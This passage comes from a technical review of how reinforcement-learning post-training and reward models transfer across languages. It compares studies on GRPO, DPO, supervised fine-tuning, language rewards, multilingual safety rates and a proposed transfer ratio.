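The nine-model average combines base models, which started with low scores and improved enormously, with post-trained models, which had less room to improve. In the three post-trained Qwen3 models, training in French raised French accuracy by an average of 11.3 points, and training in English raised it by 10.1. Swahili accuracy rose by 22.6 points with Swahili training and 8.2 with English training. English training therefore produced about 90% of the gain that French training did, but only about a third of the gain that Swahili training did. Developers who start from a finished chat model will probably see weaker transfer to low-resource languages than the table suggests.

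The advantage of training in the target language nearly disappeared on new kinds of puzzle. On the 30 kinds reserved for testing, Swahili training raised Swahili accuracy by 7.4 points, Bengali training by 6.6 and English training by 5.9. English training raised French accuracy by 8.8 points and French training by 8.7. Most of Swahili training's large advantage on the trained puzzles plausibly came from learning to understand those templates in Swahili. The more general improvement was smaller but carried over well between languages.

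Dobler and colleagues also tested the policies on mathematics problems, which were separate from the training puzzles. "Easy" combines MGSM, a set of multilingual school word problems, with the lowest level of PolyMath, another multilingual test. "Hard" covers PolyMath's three upper levels. The table gives the average change in percentage points for four of the nine models.

| Model | Easy, training language | Easy, other languages | Hard, training language | Hard, other languages |
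|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, base | +61.0 | +59.9 | +14.1 | +14.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +11.6 | +11.9 | +2.8 | +2.4 |
| SmolLM3 3B | +19.8 | +19.1 | +0.7 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, post-trained | +1.0 | +0.5 | −15.7 | −20.7 |

On easy mathematics, the other languages gained almost exactly as much as the training language. The base model started at about 17% and gained 61 points, probably because it learned to work through a question and state an answer that the checker can read, not because the puzzles taught it arithmetic. Once a model has this skill in one language, it seems to have it in all of them.

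### Hard mathematics can get worse

In the last row of the table, the post-trained Qwen3 4B got about 38% of the hard problems right before training on the puzzles and around 20% afterwards, close to the 17% that the base version reached after the same training. Training on the puzzles seems to have undone much of what the developer's post-training had added.

How much a model lost depended on the language of the prompts. The next table shows the change on hard mathematics, averaged over all tested languages.

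| Training language | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.4 | −4.2 | −3.9 |
| Spanish | −7.2 | −19.2 | −8.6 |
| Swahili | −16.2 | −25.5 | −25.7 |
| Telugu | −23.0 | −18.5 | −28.5 |
| All eleven | −12.8 | −22.4 | −8.9 |

English prompts protected the models best, and the small share of English in the mixed runs protected them less. These runs all rewarded reasoning in English, so a ban on it can't explain the losses. The losses also extended beyond the training language, including to English. After Swahili training, the 4B model scored 37.8 points lower on the English version of the hard problems. The same model had improved by 22 points on Swahili puzzles, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the loss.

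Some training runs did narrower damage, lowering accuracy on puzzles about English words, such as sorting them or spelling them backwards. On the English versions, the 4B model's accuracy fell by 19.2 points after Swahili training and 13.6 after Telugu training. With instructions in the training language, it rose by 6.6 and 7.6 points, respectively. Dobler and colleagues saw this collapse only in post-trained Qwen3 models and only with these two training languages, though Bengali training also lowered the 4B model's English accuracy by 5.4 points. The mixed run raised it by 4.5 points.

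Some of the damage may come from the training settings. The runs had no KL penalty to limit the drift and used the same settings for every model and language. Each run also used a single random seed, which is too few to trust the one-point gap between Spanish and French training. But transfer across nine models and the repeated losses in three sizes of Qwen3 are unlikely to be chance.

The larger limit is that template puzzles vary less than the questions people ask, and their answers are either right or wrong. Dobler and colleagues used no learned reward models or open-ended prompts. Their results show that a policy's training can carry over to other languages, but not that a policy trained with an English reward model would write more helpful Swahili.

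### Learning from rewards against imitating solutions

In *Beyond English-Centric Training*, Huang, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, the obvious alternative for teaching mathematics. They translated two sets of mathematics problems into other languages and, starting from the Qwen2.5 3B base model, trained a separate policy for each language and method. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on MMath500, a set of mathematics problems in six languages. The last column shows results after adding an instruction and a reward for answering in the language of the question.

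| Training language | Supervised | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning, language enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30.9 | 30.9 | – |
| English | 46.8 | 55.7 | – |
| Chinese | 39.8 | 61.3 | 53.9 |
| German | 30.6 | 61.4 | 52.0 |

After training in Chinese, models scored 61.3% with reinforcement learning and 39.8% with supervised training. Reinforcement learning also did better with SmolLM3 3B, with a larger Qwen2.5 model, and on tests of science and general knowledge. Supervised training in English even lowered accuracy on the English science questions from 21.1% to 12.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 30.0%.

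Huang and colleagues' MGSM results suggest that reinforcement learning worked better than supervised training in every language, including English, the training language. This is a simpler explanation than their conclusion that reinforcement learning generalises better across languages. Supervised training on English problems added 1.3 points in English and an average of 14.8 in the nine other languages, while reinforcement learning added 22.4 in English and 31.8 in the others. Both methods' gains carried over to the other languages, which also had more room to improve. The supervised policies did worse mainly because they learned so little from the solutions.

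Reinforcement learning in English helped some languages much more than others. It raised Bengali accuracy on MGSM from 1.2% to 47.5%, but Swahili accuracy only from 7.3% to 9.5%. SmolLM3 gained more in Swahili from the same training, going from 4.0% to 16.5%. Solving a problem still requires understanding the question, and a few thousand English problems can't teach a policy a language that pretraining barely covered.

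Similarly, *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) reports that models trained with reinforcement learning were better at using material in the prompt to translate unseen languages than models trained with supervised learning, which overfitted to the training languages.

### Why might reinforcement learning do better?

Huang and colleagues examine three possible causes: the freedom to switch languages, the sampling of the policy's own answers, and smaller changes to the model's internal representations. The evidence for the freedom to switch languages is the most convincing.

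Rewarding a policy only for correct answers can make it stop answering in the language of its training problems. After reinforcement learning on Chinese problems, the model answered Chinese questions in Chinese 0.0% of the time, down from 91.4%. After training on German problems, it also stopped answering in German, and its working on one German word problem was in English with a few German nouns. The policy trained on English problems changed much less, answering 89.0% of Chinese questions in Chinese and 96.2% of German questions in German.

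This probably explains why training on German or Chinese worked better than training on English, a result that Huang and colleagues call counterintuitive. In the German and Chinese runs, the model learned to solve everything in English, the language in which it reasons best. When the researchers forced those policies to answer in the language of the question, their scores fell to 52.0% and 53.9%, below the 55.7% of the policy trained on English. Non-English data therefore seems to help largely by pushing the model towards English.

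An instruction alone is a weaker test. It lowered the Chinese-trained policy's score from 61.3% to 53.7%, but the German-trained policy's score fell only slightly, to 60.5%. That small drop is weak evidence of how much reasoning in German lowers the score, because the policy still answered no German questions in German despite the instruction.

To study sampling, the researchers took answers from the policy after reinforcement learning, kept the correct ones and trained the original model to imitate them. When the training problems were in German, average accuracy on MGSM was 46.3% with ordinary supervised training, 66.8% with these answers and 71.5% with reinforcement learning. This fits the earlier finding on EuroLLM-9B that imitating a model's own best answers does less harm than imitating translations. However, the policy that produced the answers had already learned to solve the problems,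 probably in English. The comparison shows that its answers are good training data, but can't separate the benefit of sampling from the benefit of what the policy had already learned.

The evidence for the third cause is a plot of how far the model's final internal states moved during training. They moved least with German training, more with English training, and most when the researchers enforced German answers. German training also gave higher accuracy than English training, which is suggestive. But the plot covers only three trained policies, all from reinforcement learning, so it can't explain why supervised training did worse.

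### What does it cost to reason in the user's language?

Developers may want a policy to reason in the question's language so that people can read the reasoning as well as the answer. Huang and colleagues found that enforcing this lowered scores by 7.4 points after Chinese training and 9.4 after German training. Dobler and colleagues found a smaller gap. Across the models they compared, rewarding reasoning in English gave scores 1.3 to 4.1 points higher on average in the training languages than rewarding reasoning in the prompt's language. The gap was larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, Chinese, Japanese or German.

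A difference between the two rewards could explain part of this. Huang and colleagues gave half of the total reward for using the right language, even when the answer was wrong. Dobler and colleagues gave their language bonus only for correct answers, so a policy could not raise its reward by writing fluent nonsense in German. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) also cites an earlier experiment on a small model, in which a reward for accuracy alone reduced language consistency to zero and adding a language term restored it without lowering accuracy.

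Language rewards are limited because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the policy sometimes does. Dobler and colleagues rewarded reasoning in the prompt's language only where the original model already used that language in at least 2.5% of its reasoning. For most of the post-trained Qwen3 models and SmolLM3, this left only Chinese. A reward could fail even above this threshold. On Chinese prompts, Qwen3 4B originally reasoned in English 2.7% of the time, and it still did so 2.7% of the time after a full run of rewards for English reasoning.

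In some cases, the choice of reasoning language determined whether training helped or hurt. After training in Swahili, Gemma 3 1B improved on easy mathematics if it was rewarded for reasoning in English, but got much worse if it was rewarded for reasoning in Swahili. Gemma 3 4B showed the same pattern with Bengali. Language alone doesn't explain the drop, since the 1B model didn't show it with Bengali and the 4B model didn't show it with Swahili.

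The tendency to reason in the language of the question also has to transfer. A policy trained only on German prompts gets the same reward whether it learns to reason in German or in the language of the question. When tested on a new language, policies trained on one language reasoned in the training language 51.0% of the time, in the language of the question 35.0% and in English 9.0%. Policies trained on a mix of eleven languages consistently used the language of the question, including in languages they had not trained on. With the mix, a policy can't earn the bonus on every prompt by always reasoning in the same language.

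### Handing the language problem to a translator

A policy that can call a translator doesn't need to handle every language well if it can detect when it needs help. In *Translate-R1*, Jayarao, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 4B on 22 languages and let it call a much larger model for translations. They applied a small penalty for calls, but only when several of the policy's attempts had succeeded without translation.

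The policy kept this selective behaviour in nine held-out languages, translating less in high-resource languages than in low-resource ones. In the low-resource languages, it kept 85% of the mathematics gain and 94% of the question-answering gain of a policy that could translate without penalty. With simpler penalties, it kept at most 60% and 12%, respectively. The policy's ability to choose when to translate therefore transferred well. The accuracy figures are weaker evidence of its own ability in these languages, because they depend heavily on a translator with about 30 times as many parameters.

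When the model was trained directly in 12 low-resource languages, without the translator, its mathematics accuracy rose only from 26.2% to 28.0%. Its instruction-following score rose from 47.3% to 65.0%, so the training did work. Jayarao and colleagues conclude that reasoning can't make up for the model's failure to understand a question.

### When the answer itself must be in the language

Most of the tests so far accept the same answer in any language, so 78 is right whether the working is in German or English. Translation is different because the output has to be in the target language. *Incentivizing Parametric Knowledge via Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a model to translate the names of things that differ between cultures. It split ten languages into an Asian and Semitic group and a European and Turkic group, then trained on each group and tested on the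 other. The policy translated more names correctly in languages it had not trained on, with the share rising by 7.3 points in one direction and 6.3 in the other. The measure does not cover the quality of the sentences around the names.

*Outside the Purview of the Reward* (Raj, Malik and colleagues, 2026) reports that reasoning and answering can move in opposite directions in a 30-billion-parameter model built for English and eight Indian languages. About 36% of the model's supervised examples were in the Indian languages. The developers then ran GRPO, mostly in English, on mathematics, structured data, office tasks with software tools and multiple-choice questions. None of the rewards depended on the language of the answer.

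After 40 training steps, the score on MATH, a set of competition problems in English, had risen from 48.7% to 84.8%. On XQuAD, the model has to copy the answer to a question from a passage, and the F1 score measures how much its words overlap with those of the correct answer. F1 rose from 67.2 to 78.9 in English but fell from 36.5 to 17.2 in the Indian languages.

Most of the drop seems to involve the model answering in the wrong language. The share of XQuAD questions in Indian languages that it answered in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. A correct answer in English shares few words with a Hindi reference answer, so the model may still have understood the passages, though someone who reads only Hindi couldn't use its answers. Regrading to accept correct answers inside longer sentences barely changed the score, which rules out wordiness as the main problem.

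The policy's accuracy in Indian languages rose by 5.0 points on school mathematics and by 21.8 on IndicMMLU-Pro, a knowledge test that needs only the letter of the right option. It also translated much better from English into Indian languages, a task that makes the required language clear. Its reading and reasoning improved and it could still write in these languages, but it often failed to use the user's language when answering from a passage.

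Even in mathematics, the gain came partly from formatting answers correctly. The grader looks for a final answer in a box, a LaTeX command that marks the result. Before GRPO, the model boxed 55.2% of its answers, and 91.1% of those were correct. Afterwards it boxed 91.6%, and 92.6% of those were correct. If accuracy on boxed answers had stayed at 91.1%, the extra boxed answers would still have added 0.911 × (91.6 − 55.2), or about 33 of the 34.8 points gained across all problems pooled. The model may already have known many of these answers and failed only to box them, but Raj and colleagues did not regrade the unboxed answers to find out.

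### Does a reward protect only what it covers?

Raj and colleagues propose that the gap comes from what the reward covered. The training was mostly in English, so English skills improved broadly, including some that no reward measured, such as finding answers in a passage. In the Indian languages, the tasks that improved were mainly those that resembled the training, such as mathematics and multiple choice. Answering a Hindi question from a Hindi passage resembled it less, and nothing in the reward discouraged the model from drifting into English.

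Some of the rewards may even have encouraged it. A reply made of data fields and software commands can earn the full reward without containing any Hindi. When answers to the same prompt were in different scripts, those in the Latin alphabet earned 0.168 more reward on average. This is only an association, because the answers also differed in correctness, length and format.

A second run from the same supervised model tested a broader reward. About a fifth of its prompts asked for instructions to be followed in Indian languages. The reward for these prompts was:

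R = R_task + 0.3 R_lang − 0.3 R_rep

R_task is the share of instructions that the answer satisfies, R_lang is the share of its words in the right script, and R_rep penalises repetition. R_lang applied only to the final answer, so the policy could still reason in English. An answer that met three of four instructions without repetition would score 0.75 + 0.3 = 1.05 if it were entirely in the right script, and 0.75 if it were in English.

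In an earlier version of the run with only Indian-language data and rewards, the policy began answering English questions in Indian scripts. The final mixture included 9.9% ordinary English prompts to prevent this. Policies trained on German prompts had a similar problem and sometimes reasoned in German about questions in other languages. The table compares the three models, in per cent.

| Test | Supervised model | First run | Run with broader reward |
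|---|---|---|---|
| XQuAD, Indian languages (exact answers) | 18.8 | 12.9 | 32.0 |
| IndicQA (exact answers) | 12.8 | 12.2 | 23.5 |
| Instructions in Hindi | 52.7 | 50.6 | 72.3 |
| MATH | 48.7 | 84.8 | 86.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 66.7 | 77.3 | 63.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 51.4 | 61.3 | 48.2 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 72.9 | 74.4 | 65.4 |

The scores in Indian languages recovered and passed their starting level, and the MATH score held up. But the run scored 13.9 points lower than the first run on MMLU-Pro, 13.1 lower on LiveCodeBench and 9.0 lower on AIME, which put it below the supervised model on all three. The language term also did not reliably control the script. On one set of translated instructions, the share of output in the right script fell from 95.1% to 84.6%, although the policy followed more of the instructions.

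These results fit the coverage hypothesis but can't confirm it. The second run also had new tasks, new reward terms and extra English prompts. It sampled eight answers per prompt instead of 16 and scaled its updates differently. Any of these changes could have helped, and the Hindi practice might have been enough without a language reward. Each run used a single seed, and Raj and colleagues scored the models weeks apart. A cleaner experiment would add the Indian-language prompts first, then the language reward in a separate step.

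A later stage gives a reason to doubt the simplest version of the hypothesis. The team continued training the recovered model with a learned judge that read each answer in full and had been trained partly on comparisons in Indian languages. Within 20 steps, F1 on XQuAD in the Indian languages fell from 50.4 to 17.7. Training the damaged model to match the earlier model's word probabilities, without any reward, brought the score back to 47.1. Coverage, in the sense that the judge could read these answers, did not prevent the drop. The judge may have scored long, helpful-sounding replies above the short quotations that XQuAD requires, but Raj and colleagues did not measure its preferences directly.

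## Have reward models and policies been compared on equal terms?

No published study appears to have trained a reward model and a policy on the same preferences in the same languages and then tested both in the same unseen languages. The claim that reward models transfer better rests on separate studies with different base models, data and scores. The closest experiments don't clearly support that claim, and in one of them a policy's ability to write seemed to transfer better than its ability to judge.

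### One policy as both judge and writer

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, wanted to label training pairs in other languages with the implicit reward of an existing Llama 3 8B policy, which had been trained on English comparisons with DPO. They also measured how well this policy judged and wrote answers. For judging, they counted how often its implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 100 pairs of answers per language. For writing, they had GPT-4 compare its answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The table gives the results in per cent, with the win rate before and after the English DPO.

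| Language | Judging accuracy | Win rate before | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 71 | 6.25 | 17.35 |
| Spanish | 56 | 3.77 | 12.41 |
| Russian | 57 | 3.28 | 13.82 |
| German | 54 | 2.62 | 11.87 |
| French | 57 | 3.26 | 13.09 |

When judging answers, the policy beat guessing by 21 points in English but by an average of only 6 points in the other four languages, 29% as much. When writing answers, it gained 11.1 points in English and an average of 9.6 in the others, 86% as much. Its answers became almost twice as long, which GPT-4 may have rewarded, but after adjusting win rates for length, the average gain in the other languages was still 77% of the gain in English.

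However, each judging figure comes from 100 pairs and has a margin of error of about ten points, so no single result outside English is clearly better than guessing. The choice of pairs also favoured English. Yang and colleagues built them by scoring the policy's answers against an English version of each prompt and keeping the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. The English test used those same scores, while the tests in other languages used scores for the original prompt, which might not have separated the two answers as clearly. When Yang and colleagues kept the prompt in English, accuracy in the other four languages rose to between 61% and 69%.

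A DPO policy is also only one kind of judge. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared this kind, called an implicit reward model, with ordinary reward models, which have a scoring layer. They trained both kinds from the same six language models on the same 2,000 English comparisons. They then used GPT-4.1 to translate the answers in 200 test comparisons but left the prompts in English. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

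| Test answers | Scoring layer | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| English | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| English, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 |

The models with a scoring layer were more accurate in every row, but they lost more when the language changed. They kept 58% of their English advantage over guessing when tested in French and 64% in Spanish, while the implicit rewards kept 79% and 77%. Which kind transfers better therefore depends on whether transfer is measured by accuracy in the new language or by the share of the English advantage kept.

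Rewording the answers in English lowered the scoring-layer models' performance by 6.5 points, more than half the drop from translation, so some of what looks like a language gap may be sensitivity to new wording. Razin and colleagues also did not test what their policies write in French or Spanish, so their results compare two kinds of reward model, not a reward model with a policy's writing.

### Scores with different starting points

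Researchers usually score a reward model by its accuracy on preference pairs, and a policy by its improvement over the model it started from. A reward model's accuracy includes any ability in Korean that the base model already had, but a policy's improvement excludes that ability. This makes reward models look better at transfer even if training has the same effect on both.

Results from Dobler and colleagues show how much the conclusion can depend on whether transfer is measured by final accuracy, as for reward models, or by gain from training, as is usual for policies. After training on puzzles, the post-trained Qwen3 4B solved 81.9% of easy mathematics problems in the training language and 81.5% in other languages, which is almost perfect transfer by final accuracy. But its accuracy had risen by only 1.0 point in the training language and 0.5 in the others, so half of the gain transferred.

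Win rates have a further problem when the opponent is strong. Which language improves more can depend on whether the gain is measured in percentage points or in odds. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the policy gained fewer points in German (9.3) than in English (11.1). But its odds of winning rose about fivefold in German and threefold in English, because it had started much lower in German.

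### A transfer ratio

A fairer comparison asks how much of the benefit of training in the target language is available from training in another language:

transfer ratio = gain in the target language from source-language training / gain in the target language from target-language training

A ratio of 1 means the two kinds of training work equally well, and 0 means source-language training doesn't help. For a policy, the gain is the improvement over the starting model. For a reward model, it is how far its accuracy exceeds 50%, since studies often don't report the base model's accuracy.

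The table applies the ratio to the GRPO policies of Dobler and colleagues and to the Llama reward models of Hong and colleagues.

| Model and test | Source → target | Calculation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, puzzles | Spanish → French | 24.6 / 25.6 | 0.96 |
| Policy, puzzles | Telugu → Swahili | 20.5 / 32.2 | 0.64 |
| Reward model, all categories | English → Korean | 21.6 / 17.3 | 1.25 |
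| Reward model, ordinary chat | English → Chinese | 4.7 / 18.7 | 0.25 |

The reward models have both the highest and the lowest ratio. Four examples are too few to establish which kind of model transfers better, but they show that the language and the task can matter more than whether the model is a reward model or a policy.

Some earlier results allow a comparison using win rates for both kinds of model. In the summarisation experiments of Wu and colleagues, the ratio for foreign reward models was 1.01 with best-of-64 and 0.93 with PPO. For policies, a rough equivalent from the results of Dang and colleagues is the gain in unseen languages divided by the average gain when the same number of prompts covered all 23 languages. This is 0.20 for English-only DPO, 0.46 for English-only RLOO and 1.21 for RLOO on five languages. Reward models score higher than the policies trained only on English,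 but lower than the online policy trained on five languages. These ratios are a rough guide at best, because the tasks and base models differ and each language made up only a small part of the 23-language data.

### When the ratio misleads

A high ratio can mean that training in the target language went badly. This may have happened with the reward models that Hong and colleagues trained on machine translations. If comparisons written by Korean speakers had raised the Korean model's accuracy from 67.3% to 75%, the ratio for Korean would have fallen from 1.25 to 0.86, even with the same English model. On Chinese reasoning, the English-trained model scored 79.3% and the Chinese-trained one 52.6%. The ratio is 29.3 / 2.6, or about 11, mostly because the Chinese-trained model barely beat guessing.

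Using chance as the baseline can also distort the ratio. If the base model, when prompted, would have judged 65% of the Korean pairs correctly, then English training added 6.6 points and Korean training 2.3, for a ratio of 2.9 instead of 1.25. If it would have scored 70%, then English training raised accuracy slightly and Korean training lowered it, making the ratio negative.

For policies, the transfer ratio can be high even when training makes the policy worse across languages. On hard mathematics, the post-trained Qwen3 4B's performance dropped by 15.7 in the training language and by 20.7 in other languages. Dividing the second drop by the first gives 1.32, which looks like excellent transfer.

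The ratio also depends on how closely the test resembles the training. From Telugu to Swahili, it was 0.64 on the kinds of puzzle that Dobler and colleagues used in training, but 0.88 (6.5 / 7.4) on new kinds. For these reasons, a ratio is informative only alongside the two gains and the starting score.

### A reward model and policies trained on the same translations

An early safety study, *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024), trained reward models and policies on the same translated data, but tested them mainly in the training languages. The study used NLLB to translate HH-RLHF, an English set of human preferences between answers, into four other high-resource languages (Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu).

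They first trained Llama 2 7B to imitate safe answers in all ten languages. They then trained one multilingual reward model on the translated comparisons and used it to improve the policy with PPO. To test safety, they gave each policy harmful prompts and had GPT-4 classify the answers as harmful, harmless or irrelevant. The harmful rate is the share of harmful answers after excluding irrelevant ones. The table gives the results as percentages.

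| Measure | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model accuracy | 63.3 | 49.4 |
| Harmful rate, base model | 77.4 | 80.4 |
| Harmful rate, after supervised training | 57.4 | 70.6 |
| Harmful rate, after PPO | 66.0 | 78.0 |

In low-resource languages, the reward model did no better than guessing, even though its training data included those languages, and the policy trained with it was hardly safer than the base model. The reward model therefore had no visible advantage over the policy in these languages. PPO also undid part of the benefit of supervised training in both high-resource and low-resource languages, so a reward model that was right 63% of the time wasn't good enough to help even in high-resource languages.

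The harmful rate covers only relevant answers, which the base model gave to just 33.0% of prompts in high-resource languages and 24.8% in low-resource ones. PPO barely changed these figures. Multiplying the average rates suggests that the share of all prompts that got a harmful answer fell after PPO from about 26% to 22% in high-resource languages and from 20% to 18% in low-resource ones. Llama 2's official chat version had a much lower harmful rate in high-resource languages, 35.6%, but it gave relevant answers to 90.8% of prompts. It therefore gave harmful answers to about 32% of all prompts, compared with the base model's 26%.

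Shen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is pretraining, where the model saw too little text in low-resource languages. They argue that the later training data can't explain the gap because it was balanced across languages. They also repeated the supervised training on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with further pretraining on many languages. The resulting model's harmful rate was 68.2% in low-resource languages and 55.0% in high-resource ones.

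Both groups improved by 2.4 points, so the gap between them stayed at 13.2 points. If scarce pretraining text were the main cause of the gap, adding more should have helped the low-resource languages more. The extra pretraining may have been too small to show this effect, but the result weakly supports the conclusion.

Translation is another plausible cause. The same relatively small model translated the training data, the test prompts and the policies' answers. GPT-4 then classified the translated answers in English. If the model translated a safe and a harmful answer into similarly garbled Kamba, the reward model would have had little to learn from. Balanced amounts of data don't rule this out. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that translation adds noise, and they did not have people check the ratings.

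Later work suggests that the quality of the safety data matters too. A review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), describes an attempt to teach open models to refuse by training them on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini. Training on the unfiltered data raised the success rate of attacks by up to 16.6 points because some of the refusals were ambiguous. Removing those made the increase smaller.

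In one experiment, Shen and colleagues tested policies in unseen languages by fine-tuning on a single language at a time. Training on a high-resource language made the policy safer only in high-resource languages, and training on a low-resource language did not make it safer in either group. They did not train matching reward models on one language, so the experiment does not show whether reward models would have transferred better.

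### A matched experiment

A fair test would start from one multilingual model and one set of English comparisons. The starting model should generate the answers in those comparisons, to avoid the mismatch between DPO and online training in Dang and colleagues' experiment. Researchers would then train three models and test them in held-out languages, such as Korean and Swahili.

| Model | English training data | Pair accuracy | Best-of-n | Written answers |
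|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model with a scoring layer | the comparisons | yes | yes | – |
| DPO policy | the same comparisons | yes, by implicit reward | yes, by implicit reward | yes |
| Online policy | the same prompts, scored by the reward model | yes, by implicit reward | yes, by implicit reward | yes |

For best-of-n, every model would choose among the same answers from the starting policy. Native speakers would then compare the chosen answers, and the two trained policies' own answers, with an ordinary answer from the starting policy. This would measure both judging and writing by how much they improve the user's answer. Pair accuracy would help explain the result, and could be measured on the M-RewardBench pairs from Gureja and colleagues, even though they are machine-translated.

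To calculate a transfer ratio, researchers would also need to train all three models in each target language. The Korean comparisons should come from Korean speakers judging Korean answers, and some of the prompts should be originally written in Korean, then translated into English for the English models. Researchers should also measure how well the starting model judges when prompted, and test the reward models on paraphrased English, as Razin and colleagues did.

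A fair comparison also requires a similar amount of optimisation. Best-of-64 moves the distribution of answers away from the starting policy by a KL divergence of at most log 64 − 63/64, or about 3.2, so training shouldn't move the policy much more or much less than that. Researchers could match the distance in English and then measure it in Korean to see whether English training changes the policy's Korean at all.

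Human ratings are expensive, but automatic judges are least reliable in low-resource languages, where they would be most useful for this experiment. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites a test of judges' consistency across 25 languages. The average Fleiss' kappa was only about 0.3 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), and consistency was particularly poor in low-resource languages.

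The experiment would also need many ratings. Suppose training in Korean raises the win rate by 10 points and training in English raises it by 8, each measured on 1,000 independent comparisons. The ratio of the English gain to the Korean gain is 0.8, with a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.4. A study with a few hundred prompts could easily miss a real difference between reward models and policies.

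A further run could train an online policy on Korean prompts with the English reward model. If this policy improved much more in Korean than the one trained on English prompts, the English reward model would be good enough for Korean, and the other policy would have lacked practice at writing Korean answers.

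## Why might judging carry over to new languages more readily than writing?

A reward model's output has the same form in every language, while a policy has to find different words in each one. Training can also reinforce a good answer only if the policy sometimes writes one. These two explanations fit the evidence best, but they predict a gap between judging and writing only for some tasks and training methods. Another common explanation is that languages share internal representations, but this helps policies as well as reward models. It is also common to argue that a policy's training is tied to particular tokens, but researchers have proved this only for a very simplified model.

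### Shared internal states

A reward model with a scoring layer computes its score from the final hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the prompt and the answer. If a Korean answer produces nearly the same state as its English translation, a scoring layer trained on English will give both nearly the same score. If this explanation is right, transfer should be good for languages that the base model represents much as it represents English, and poor for other languages.

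There is a lot of evidence that language models represent different languages in overlapping ways. According to *LangFIR* (2026), earlier work on Llama 2 and similar models found that the middle layers map text into a space of concepts aligned with English, and that later layers shift towards the words of the target language. *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (2026) describes a recurring finding that similar concepts in different languages produce nearby states. The overlap depends on training. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) measured how many more concepts English and Mandarin texts share inside a model than shuffled pairs of texts do. The difference was close to zero in GPT-2, which learned mostly from English, and larger in multilingual Llama and Qwen models.

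However, the middle layers are not neutral between languages. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) ran 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament's proceedings in Spanish, Portuguese and French through Llama 3.2 1B and averaged the hidden states for each language to find its centre. In the first, middle and last layers, at least 98% of the sentences were nearest to the centre of their own language, although the three versions of each sentence meant the same thing. A classifier identifying about 200 languages from the hidden states reached an average F1 score of 0.88 to 0.91 at every layer. *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that a second pretraining language changes where a model places even English concepts, most of all in the middle layers.

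These results are compatible with good transfer. Suppose every Korean state were the matching English state plus one fixed vector. The Korean sentences would form a separate cluster that a classifier could recognise perfectly. But the fixed vector would add the same amount to every Korean score, so the ranking of Korean answers would match the English ranking. Martins and Dunn accept that their findings don't rule out shared concepts, and they tested only one small model.

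*Understanding Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Hämmerl, Libovický and Fraser, 2024) distinguishes two requirements for alignment. The strict one is that a sentence's state must be closer to that of its translation than to that of any other sentence in its own language. The looser one is that the states must have some projection in which the features that matter for the task outweigh those of the language. Hämmerl et al. conjecture that transfer works if the prediction layer finds such a projection. If so, a reward model's scoring layer needs to meet only the looser requirement to work in a new language.

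Poor reading would do more harm, because a scoring layer can't recover content that the state doesn't contain. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (da Silva and Eicher, 2026) separated reading from writing by having five models read the same articles in different languages and always answer in English. The average score was 0.456 for English passages and 0.078 lower across 16 other languages, a loss of about 17%. Scores tended to drop more for languages with fewer resources.

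Some of this loss may come from the scoring method rather than poor comprehension. The score counts words shared with an English reference answer, and a model that reads an English passage can copy its wording. That would explain why the gap was largest on questions that only required finding or rearranging information. Human judges also preferred the answers from higher-resource languages, but only in 61.6% of the pairs where they had a preference. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees* (2026) tested three models in 12 languages and found that they understood several Romance languages better than English.

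Internal states shared across languages can explain why an English-trained reward model works in Korean at all, but not why a policy would do worse, since the policy starts from the same states. When Li, Yong and Bach made models less toxic in 17 languages by training on English alone, a small set of shared neurons seemed to be responsible. The difference has to come from what each model does with its states.

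### What each model learns from one comparison

Razin and colleagues worked out how training on a single comparison changes an explicit reward model, which has a scoring layer, and an implicit one, which scores answers by a policy's probabilities. They assume that training doesn't change the hidden states.

The explicit model's score is r(x, y) = u · h(x, y), where h is the hidden state after the prompt and answer, and u is the scoring layer. One step of gradient descent on the Bradley-Terry loss gives:

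u ← u + ηg [ h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻) ]

Here η is the learning rate and g is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong ranking. The score of a new answer y′ to a new prompt x′ changes by:

Δr(x′, y′) = ηg h(x′, y′) · [ h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻) ]

The new answer's score rises if its state aligns more closely with the preferred answer's state than with the rejected one's. The answer's words affect the score only through that state.

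The policy instead has one output vector, U_v, for each token v in its vocabulary. If answers are one token long, its log-probability for v is:

log π(v|x) = U_v · h(x) − log Σ exp( U_w · h(x) )

The sum runs over all tokens w, so it is the same for both answers and cancels when the loss compares them. The training step changes only two output vectors:

U_y⁺ ← U_y⁺ + ηgβ h(x)

U_y⁻ ← U_y⁻ − ηgβ h(x)

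For a small step, the implicit reward of a new answer changes by:

Δr(x′, y′) = ηgβ² [ h(x′) · h(x) ] · ( 1[y′ = y⁺] − 1[y′ = y⁻] − π(y⁺|x′) + π(y⁻|x′) )

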